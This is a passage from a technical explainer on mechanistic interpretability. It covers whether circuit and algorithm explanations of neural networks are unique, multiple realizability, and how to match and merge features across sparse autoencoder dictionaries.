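The result of step 2 depends on which translations we allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with two circuits for the hierarchical equality task, which takes two pairs of objects as input. One circuit compares the first pair to get $B_1$, compares the second pair to get $B_2$, and answers yes if $B_1 = B_2$. The other also compares the first pair to get $D_1$, but it computes the answer $D_2$ directly from all four objects without using $D_1$.

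We can translate the second circuit's variables into the first's without losing information by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and letting $B_2$ record whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. If we allow this translation, the two circuits are redescriptions of each other, even though they look like different algorithms. Otherwise they are rivals, because changing $B_1$ always changes the answer, while changing $D_1$ alone never does.

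Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps shows why it is unsafe to leave the class of allowed translations unspecified. If the class is large enough, nearly every disagreement could pass for a difference of wording. The verdict should therefore name the class, as in "redescriptions under rotation", because "redescriptions" alone is too vague.

### When the evidence cannot choose

A tie between two explanations may come from the tests rather than from the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does one containing only $B$. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one does not help. No rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can choose between the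 circuits, because exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged.

When $X=0$ and $A$ is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead refutes the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. The circuit containing both units predicts every result. The two small circuits therefore compete if each is claimed to be the whole mechanism, and both are wrong. If each is claimed only to be sufficient, both are right, and the larger circuit combines them.

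Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could determine it uniquely. To apply the idea to explanations, the Dead Salmons paper has researchers specify three things:

- a distribution $\mu$ over questions about the network, such as "what is the output if we set $A$ to 1?"
- a class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, such as all circuits built from neurons
- a measure $D$ of how far a predicted answer is from the true one

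The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(N)$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The task is identifiable if a single explanation in $\mathcal E$ has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore, such as a rotation. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme as $1 - L_\mu$, with $\mu$ spread evenly over swaps and $D$ equal to 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one.

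If some explanation in $\mathcal E$ answers everything correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. A tie on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that two explanations will stay tied as questions are added, though narrowing the questions can never break the tie.

The paper attributes ties to two causes. In underspecification, the class of explanations is so flexible that many members fit the same data, as happens with powerful probes. The usual remedy is to restrict the class. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that can each produce the behavior alone. The remedy is to test more specific interventions, such as setting $A$ to 1. Finding that intervention was easy here because we knew where the pathways were. In a large network, the pathways may depend on context, and nobody has a general way to find the intervention that distinguishes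 them.

The same difficulty arises in language models, where results so far are mixed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found separate sets of neurons that each flip the same answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits with different connections performed the same computation. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

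### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations pass the field's usual tests when it is possible to check every candidate. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search began by running every possible subnetwork on its own. A subnetwork counted as a perfect circuit if it reproduced XOR without error, and 85 did. The next step was to look for interpretations of each circuit, meaning ways to split every neuron's activations into 0 and 1 and assign the neuron a logic gate consistent with its inputs. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

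The second search started from two candidate algorithms, each a formula for XOR, and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Both formulas passed, with 159 perfect minimal mappings between them. A mapping is not minimal if another one assigns a value to a wider range of activations.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one minimal mapping. The larger figures are undercounts because the search skipped the densest circuits to keep the computation manageable.

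Training the network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, after which the change was no longer significant. They had expected a fall, reasoning that a network with more tasks would have less spare capacity for each. This gives some hope that large models, which perform many tasks, have fewer explanations for each one, but a language model is far more complex than a network that computes four logic gates.

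To test a larger network, they trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its hidden layers had 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons. They could not enumerate circuits in the wide layers, so they cut the network after the first three-neuron layer, searched only the second half, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can follow any valid circuit in the first half, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the first half has one. This shows that realistic inputs don't remove the problem, though the part they searched was still tiny.

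### How many of them are rivals?

Méloux and colleagues describe most of the XOR network's 45,702 explanations as incompatible, by their definition. Nobody has sorted all of them by whether an experiment could tell them apart. But the paper lists some explanations of a second XOR network with the same layout, and those are few enough to sort by hand.

One circuit in that network has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 interpretations. These interpretations use only six sets of thresholds, with four interpretations for each set.

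When the interpretations use different thresholds, they often split the same activations at different points. One neuron in the first layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when only one is, and its highest when neither is. If we split its activations at $-0.003$, the neuron computes "not both". If we split them at $0.321$, it computes "neither". Both readings are correct, and both are coarser versions of an account in which the neuron has three levels. The interpretations can still compete over which of these differences the next layer uses.

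Where the thresholds are the same, the four interpretations give every neuron the same value on every input. They differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. For example, let $P$ and $Q$ be the two neurons in the second hidden layer. In one interpretation, the output is on whenever $P$ is off, while another also requires $Q$ to be on. No input turns both neurons off, so running the network normally cannot distinguish the two interpretations.

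A single swap can distinguish the two interpretations. On the input $(0,1)$, $P$ is off and $Q$ is on. On $(1,1)$, $Q$ is off. If we run the network on $(0,1)$ and replace $Q$ with its value from $(1,1)$, both neurons are off, and one interpretation predicts an output of 1 while the other predicts 0. The two interpretations do compete, but both are on the list only because the search that began with circuits tested interpretations without swaps.

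The search that began with algorithms found some explanations more than once. In this second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas, and four had perfect mappings. In one, XOR is true when "either" is true and "both" is false. In another, XOR is true when "both" and "neither" are false. Each of these two formulas has two mappings, which use the same neurons as the other formula's mappings but with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, so the two formulas give the same explanation.

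The two mappings of the first formula are more interesting. They agree that a neuron $T$ carries "both", but one puts "either" in neuron $R$ and the other puts it in neuron $S$. It would be natural to suppose that the network simply stores "either" twice. Their perfect scores rule out anything so simple. The first two rows below are swaps that those scores already cover:

| Run on | Taken from another run | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | Output |
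|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $R$ from $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1, if the $R$ mapping is perfect |
| $(0,1)$ | $S$ from $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0, if the $S$ mapping is perfect |
| $(0,0)$ | $R$ and $T$ from $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0, the same state as the row above |

In the last row, the $R$ mapping predicts 1, because "either" is now true and "both" is still false, but the actual output has to be 0. The same argument with $R$ and $S$ exchanged shows that the $S$ mapping also fails. So if both mappings have perfect scores on single swaps, both fail on a double swap. The network must respond to a difference in $T$ that neither mapping represents. The scores don't reflect this failure because they test one variable at a time.

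The total of 45,702 therefore mixes rival mechanisms with coarser and finer readings of the same activations, and one further swap would tell some of the rivals apart. It also counts a perfect circuit twice if adding a superfluous connection leaves it perfect. Even so, the result shows that neither perfect accuracy nor perfect scores on single swaps are enough to justify calling an explanation "the circuit" or "the algorithm".

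### One algorithm in many networks

So far the question has been which of several algorithms one network runs. Philosophers call this underdetermination, where the evidence about one system fits several theories. Multiple realizability means that physically different systems can share one algorithm or one mental state. People confuse the two because in both cases mechanisms and descriptions don't match one to one, but they require different evidence. We resolve underdetermination by intervening further on the same network, and establish multiple realization by comparing networks or parts of one network. Finding an algorithm in a second network does not show that the first one runs it.

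In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam used multiple realizability to argue against the theory that every mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. The theory requires a single physical-chemical state for pain in every creature that can feel it, and likewise for every other mental state. It fails if mammals and octopuses share even one mental state with different physical correlates. Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. For networks, this suggests that a coarse description can be correct and general even if no finer description holds across all the systems the coarse one covers.

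Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), extended the argument from mental states to laws. He argued against reductivism, which he defined as the view that every science reduces to physics. Economics has laws about monetary exchange, but an exchange may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Replacing a coarse description with a fine one may therefore lose a regularity. Similarly, an account of a network in terms of "the subject is plural" may support predictions that a list of neurons doesn't, because the list changes from one model to the next.

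Jaegwon Kim drew the opposite conclusion in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample tested is jadeite, the results provide little evidence about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. Kim argued that if pain has very different physical bases, "pain" may be no better, and each kind of creature may need its own reduction. The same reasoning favors splitting a coarse variable if evidence about one of its realizations does not carry over to the others. For example, if a "plural subject" variable covers one mechanism for short sentences and another for long ones, tests on short sentences provide little evidence about the variable as a whole.

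In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned whether the examples were fair. They pointed out that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different species, partly by what those areas do. The octopus example seems persuasive because it describes the mental state coarsely enough that humans and octopuses share it, but describes the brain finely enough that they differ. When both are described at the same level of detail, much of the mismatch goes away. Anyone comparing "the same algorithm" across "different circuits" can easily make this mistake, because people usually describe an algorithm in a few words and a circuit as hundreds of nodes.

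Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that two things realize a function in different ways only if they differ in how they perform it. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not meet this condition. A corkscrew with levers and one that relies on a straight pull arguably do, because they get the cork out differently. By this standard, two networks that run the same steps in differently numbered neurons are a single realization. To count as two, they would have to share a description at a coarser grain and differ in their steps at a finer one.

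Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measure whether two networks implement the same algorithm without identifying either algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then test whether a variant's internal representations are more similar to its parent's or to the other network's. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are equally frequent.

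The researchers tested this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The four sorting algorithms can count as one algorithm or four, depending on how finely we distinguish algorithms, so an intermediate score describes them better than a yes or no would.

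The same measure separated two families of language models on indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. Models that succeed at the same task therefore don't necessarily share an algorithm, though a more abstract description may still cover different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes such a description for networks trained on modular addition.

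### Does there have to be one explanation?

If several explanations still remain, some may think the work is unfinished, because a network does what it does in one way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs.

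Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. It would similarly be a miracle if a network predicted new data well without having learned anything about the structure of the data. And it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation predicted the network's activations layer by layer, including under interventions, but had nothing to do with how the network works.

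This is a good argument that there is something to find, but a much weaker one that only one explanation is true. The neuron and direction accounts of $y=2a$ both predict every activation and every intervention, so if success shows that an account is true, both are true. A defender can fairly reply that these are one explanation in two notations, but then the claim is only that the explanation is unique up to redescription, and it must also allow for coarser and finer versions. The Dead Salmons paper adds that even someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so the problem of identifiability remains.

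Explanatory pluralists do not expect a single account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they take from Sharkey and colleagues. They point out that biological mechanisms contain other mechanisms. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple step, while a lower-level account explains that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more mechanistic than the other. For neural networks, which account matters depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

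Pluralism works well for redescriptions, levels of detail and differences in coverage, but it doesn't help with rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues fixed the goal and the method of simplification so that no one could attribute the disagreement to a difference in purpose. If one explanation predicts an output of 1 after a swap and the other predicts 0, they can't both be correct, whatever the research aim. The Dead Salmons paper makes the same distinction. Researchers are free to choose the questions, the class of explanations and the measure of error, but once they have chosen, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

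Pragmatists only require an explanation to let us predict and control the network, and see no need to ask whether it is the true one. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Two explanations of a network could coexist in the same way if they agreed on everything anyone might want to do with it.

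It is hard to know that two explanations agree on everything. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that for one fixed behaviour of one fixed network, an explanation that gives full control leaves little more to ask for. But researchers are almost never in that position, because they have seen only a sample of the network's behaviour, they may want to know how further training will change it, and the task is usually open-ended. Two explanations that are equally useful today may lead researchers to opposite conclusions about an input that nobody has tried.

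An explanation can also be useful without showing what a network learned. The Dead Salmons paper is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected a response to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The paper reports a comparable result for BERT, an early language model. Simple classifiers trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. The classifiers might satisfy someone who only wanted to predict sentiment. But as explanations of what BERT learned, they have not yet beaten the random-weight baseline, so it would be premature to ask which other explanation they compete with.

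## Matching and merging the features of two dictionaries

If two teams explain the same behaviour of a model using latents from their own SAEs, they need to know which latents in one dictionary correspond to which in the other. Otherwise they can't tell whether their explanations compete or describe the same thing in different terms. Estimates of how many latents have a counterpart vary widely.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found much more agreement between seeds: 91.8 percent for SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0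 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768.

Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the dictionaries, since the share fell in both papers as the SAEs got wider. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, which shared 42 percent of their latents, not far below Peng and colleagues' 54.5 percent at the same width. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter rule. They counted a latent as shared only if its decoder direction and its encoder direction both matched the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. The encoder direction is the row of $W_{\text{in}}$ that determines when the latent is active. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Their SAEs also decompose text embeddings, in which a model represents a whole text as one vector, so the results may not carry over to the layers of a language model.

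Width may not be the only reason Peng and colleagues' figures fall. Both papers mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. Peng and colleagues used $k=32$ for the two smaller sizes and $k=64$ for the largest, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger $k$ reduces the overlap.

The share of latents with a match can fall as SAEs grow, even while the number of matches rises. At 512 latents, 470 had a match (91.8 percent), while at 32,768 latents, 17,856 did (54.5 percent). Peng and colleagues predict this pattern because they suppose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, and that larger SAEs find more of these, starting with the most common. Their results support this, since about 70 percent of the latents in their SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072.

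Too little training data also lowers the share of latents that match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of latents met a strict matching rule at 5 million tokens and 29 percent did at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if another training run would produce mostly different latents.

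### What counts as a match

A latent has a direction, a pattern of activation and an effect on the output, and two latents can agree in one of these respects but not in the others. Write $z_j$ for the activation value of latent $j$, $d_j$ for its decoder direction, scaled to length one, and $k$ for a latent in the other dictionary. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures:

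- Decoder similarity is the cosine $d_j \cdot d_k$.
- Activation similarity is $\rho_{jk} = \mathbb E[z_jz_k]\big/\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_j^2]\,\mathbb E[z_k^2]}$. It is 1 if the latents are always active together in the same proportion, and 0 if they are never active together.
- Causal similarity has the same form, but compares how the output changes when we subtract each latent's contribution, $z_jd_j$ or $z_kd_k$, from the activations.

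Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, even with perfect reconstruction. Suppose a layer's activations are always $s\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is a positive number that varies from input to input. An SAE could use one latent when $s$ is at most 2 and another when $s$ is larger. Both latents have the direction $g$, but they are never active together. If two dictionaries both contain this pair, we cannot tell from decoder directions which latent in one corresponds to which in the other.

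For the opposite case, let the activations be $s(g_1+g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent can have decoder vector $g_1$ and another $g_2$, both with activation $s$. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

Causal similarity depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. If the rest is linear, with matrix $J$, causal similarity equals $\rho_{jk}$ times the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. This cosine can differ greatly from decoder similarity. In the toy network with output $h_1 + h_2$, latents along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a decoder similarity of 0, yet each adds its activation to the output. Latents along $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ have a decoder similarity of 0.96, but one raises the output by 0.2 per unit of activation and the other lowers it by 0.2.

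The usual cutoff of 0.7 is lenient, since it accepts directions up to about 45.6 degrees apart. In the toy network, the direction $u$ has a cosine of 0.707 with $h_1$, so a latent along $u$ and a latent along $h_1$ would count as a match, although swapping one has a different effect from swapping the other.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measured how often matched latents have the same effect. Li trained SAEs from several seeds on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired their latents by decoder direction. For each pair, Li removed one latent, then separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size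 of the SAE. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed.

We can calculate the same error at the layer where the latents are, without running the rest of the model:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the partner's root-mean-square activation divided by the first latent's. Removing nothing gives $r=0$ and an error of 1. If two latents are equally strong and just meet a 0.7 cutoff on both similarities, the error is $2 - 2(0.49) = 1.02$, so removing the partner is a slightly worse substitute for removing the first latent than removing nothing. With equal strengths, an error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.875.

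Applying the limit of 0.25 to the layer error correctly predicted the output test result for at least 98.7 percent of pairs in each setting. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but on a second sample of latents it also did better than a rule based only on directions. The layer error is therefore a good way to screen many pairs with little computation, but because it gives a few wrong predictions, the pairs that an explanation relies on also need the output test.

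### Giving each latent one partner

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so two dictionaries can contain the same latents in different orders. Researchers usually match them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one so as to maximise the total similarity. Suppose $A_1$ has a similarity of 0.9 with $B_1$ and 0.85 with $B_2$, while $A_2$ has 0.8 with $B_1$ and 0.3 with $B_2$. Pairing the most similar latents first would match $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_2$, for a total of 1.2. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs $A_1$ with $B_2$ and $A_2$ with $B_1$, for a total of 1.65.

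In practice this rarely matters much. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share of matches by taking each latent's nearest neighbour. Both methods assign a partner even to a latent with no real counterpart, so we still need a cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues point out that matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction can give the same partner even when neither of its directions is very similar to the latent's.

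One-to-one matching also assumes that the two dictionaries divide things up in the same way. If one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to three in a large one, at least two of the three must be left unmatched or matched to the wrong latent.

### Dividing a latent among several partners

Optimal transport allows a latent to have several partners. It is a general method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, and people often explain it as moving piles of earth. Here each latent is a pile, whose size is the latent's energy, $\mathbb E[z_j^2]$. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's energy by the total for its dictionary, which gives shares $p_j$ in one dictionary and $q_k$ in the other. A transport plan $T$ states how much of each share $p_j$ goes to each latent $k$. Row $j$ of the plan must add up to $p_j$ and column $k$ to $q_k$. The chosen plan minimises

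$$\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\text{KL}(T\,\|\,pq^\top), \qquad c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$$

The first term is the cost of the plan, which is low if energy goes to latents with similar activations. The second penalises plans that differ from spreading every latent's energy in proportion to $q$. This penalty makes the solution unique and fast to compute, but it also makes the plan send a little energy everywhere.

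Two features can match partly, and more closely in one direction than the other. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on a very small model of children's stories. Two latents from different seeds both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 percent of one latent's energy went to the other, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the other's energy. Replacing the larger latent with the smaller one would lose nearly half of what the larger one does.

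#### A latent that splits

Consider a latent for numbers in one dictionary. In another, suppose one latent for dates and one for prices do the same job, both with the same decoder direction as the original. On each input with a number, exactly one of them is active, with the same value that the original would have. Let 64 percent of the original latent's energy come from dates and 36 percent from prices. Setting the original's energy to 1, the activation similarities are

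$$\rho_{\text{dates}} = \frac{0.64}{\sqrt{1\times0.64}} = 0.8, \qquad \rho_{\text{prices}} = \frac{0.36}{\sqrt{1\times0.36}} = 0.6$$

Each similarity is the square root of the latent's share of the original's energy. A cutoff of 0.7 keeps the dates latent and rejects the prices latent, although the prices latent accounts for 36 percent of that energy. If the original had split evenly into three, each part would have a similarity of 0.58 and the cutoff would reject them all.

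The transport plan correctly sends 0.64 of the energy to dates and 0.36 to prices. Its transport cost is $0.64\times0.4 + 0.36\times0.8 = 0.544$ even though the two dictionaries make exactly the same contribution to the reconstruction, so a positive cost doesn't mean that either dictionary has lost anything. If we accept only the match with dates and remove the dates latent in place of the original, Li's layer error is 0.36, which is above the limit of 0.25. Removing both the dates and prices latents gives an error of zero.

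#### A latent that absorbs part of another

Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". In some SAEs, the general latent does not activate on "lion", and the specific one activates in its place.

Suppose the first SAE has no absorption. A quarter of its L latent's energy comes from "lion", and on that word its L and lion latents are equally active, with perpendicular directions. In the second SAE, the L latent is silent on "lion", and the lion latent's direction is the sum of both original directions, rescaled to length one. Applying Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption, without the penalty term, gives this plan:

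| | L latent, second SAE | Lion latent, second SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L latent, first SAE | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lion latent, first SAE | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The absorption appears in the upper right cell. Of the 0.8 in the first SAE's L latent, the 0.2 that comes from "lion" goes to the second SAE's lion latent.

The two L latents have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.87, and the two lion latents have similarities of 0.707 and 1. One-to-one matching with a 0.7 cutoff on both measures would accept both pairs and miss the difference between the lion latents. Removing the second SAE's lion latent also removes the information that the word starts with L, so the layer error for the lion pair is 1. Anyone who merged the lion latents would attribute effects of the first letter to lions.

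These calculations include only the latents involved. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same energy, and the plan must assign all of it, even where no similar latent exists. We therefore need to check the cost of each large entry in the plan before treating it as a correspondence. The penalty term makes the cost positive even when we compare a dictionary with itself, so the cost of that comparison is a useful baseline. The plan also depends on the texts used to measure activations, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that a large entry does not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

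### Stitching a larger dictionary into a smaller one

Once we know how latents correspond, we can try to merge the dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They sorted the larger SAE's latents into two groups by decoder similarity. A latent is novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a replacement latent, meant to take the place of something the smaller SAE already has.

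Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, while adding replacement latents tended to make it worse because the stitched SAE then counted the same information twice. To avoid this, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the cutoff, then swapped whole linked groups at a time. By adding novel latents and swapping groups, they moved step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average.

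The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries leave things out. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22 percent higher on inputs with "make sure" than on others, compared with 13 percent for the larger SAE.

The groups can become large. Leask and colleagues imagine a small SAE with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes, and a large SAE with one for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square". If the small SAE's directions are perpendicular and each combination is an equal mix of two of them, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". The links then connect all 15 latents, so we have to swap them together. The large SAE needs one active latent per coloured shape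 instead of two, so it has a lower sparsity penalty, although it contains no new information.

The cutoff fails with a third property, such as size. "Large blue square" would have a similarity of only $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ with each of its parts, so it would count as novel even though it adds nothing. Leask and colleagues use the cutoff as a shortcut, because testing every combination of latents would take too long, and they set it to 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. If a latent matters to an explanation, it should be tested directly to see whether adding it improves reconstruction.

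#### Breaking latents into smaller parts

If latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones, we may be able to translate them into their parts. Leask and colleagues built a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the 49,152 latents of a large SAE, with about four meta-latents active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

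In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a meta-SAE can serve as a rough translation from a large dictionary into a small one. But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so an explanation that replaces the Einstein latent with its parts must include the remainder as another error term.

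Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs tend to learn combinations, so increasing their size will not produce a set of indivisible features. Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They predict that general features absorbed by specific ones will return alongside them if the SAE is large enough and can use enough latents at once. In their SAE with 512 latents, one latent covered most words starting with "a". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent covered fewer than 40 percent of words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had latents of their own. At 131,072, a general latent again covered over 90 percent of each group, alongside the specific latents.

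Differences in sparsity may explain some of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2 had between 35 and 44 latents active at a time, even as the SAEs grew to 98,304 latents. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. When they gave the small SAEs as many active latents as the large ones, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared in the middle of the range. This suggests a tight limit on active latents forces an SAE to combine features. Peng and colleagues have tested only text embeddings so far, and they treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for indivisible features, which assumes part of what they want to show.

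### Ensembles and pools

The simplest way to merge dictionaries is to keep all their features. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) prove that averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to concatenating their dictionaries and dividing the activation values by the number of SAEs. They compare this with boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones.

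Averaging and boosting each used eight SAEs and were compared with a single SAE of the same total size. On Gemma 2 2B, the single SAE explained 94.8 percent of the variance, averaging 97.4 percent, and boosting 99.5 percent. On two smaller models, averaging did worse than the single SAE, while boosting again did best.

Averaging keeps near-copies of the same latent, which makes interventions harder. If eight SAEs each have a latent for gender, each copy supplies about an eighth of the total, so removing one leaves most of the information in place. Gadgil and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts professions. They ablated the 20 latents most related to gender and scored the result on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a classifier trained on balanced data). For professors and nurses, averaging scored 0.021, the single SAE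 0.047 and boosting 0.066. All three scores are low, but averaging scored lowest for every pair of professions, probably because 20 latents weren't enough to cover all the copies.

An averaged ensemble is a list of latents with no rule for how they relate to one another. Boosting produces fewer duplicate latents, but it cannot merge two existing dictionaries, because each SAE must be trained on the errors of the one before.

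In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) instead remove near-copies and keep the latents that recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

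To merge the dictionaries, they went through the SAEs in order and added a latent to a pool only if its similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. On a standard benchmark, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE on how well a language model could describe its latents and on finding known concepts in single latents, but slightly lower on two tests that involve ablating latents.

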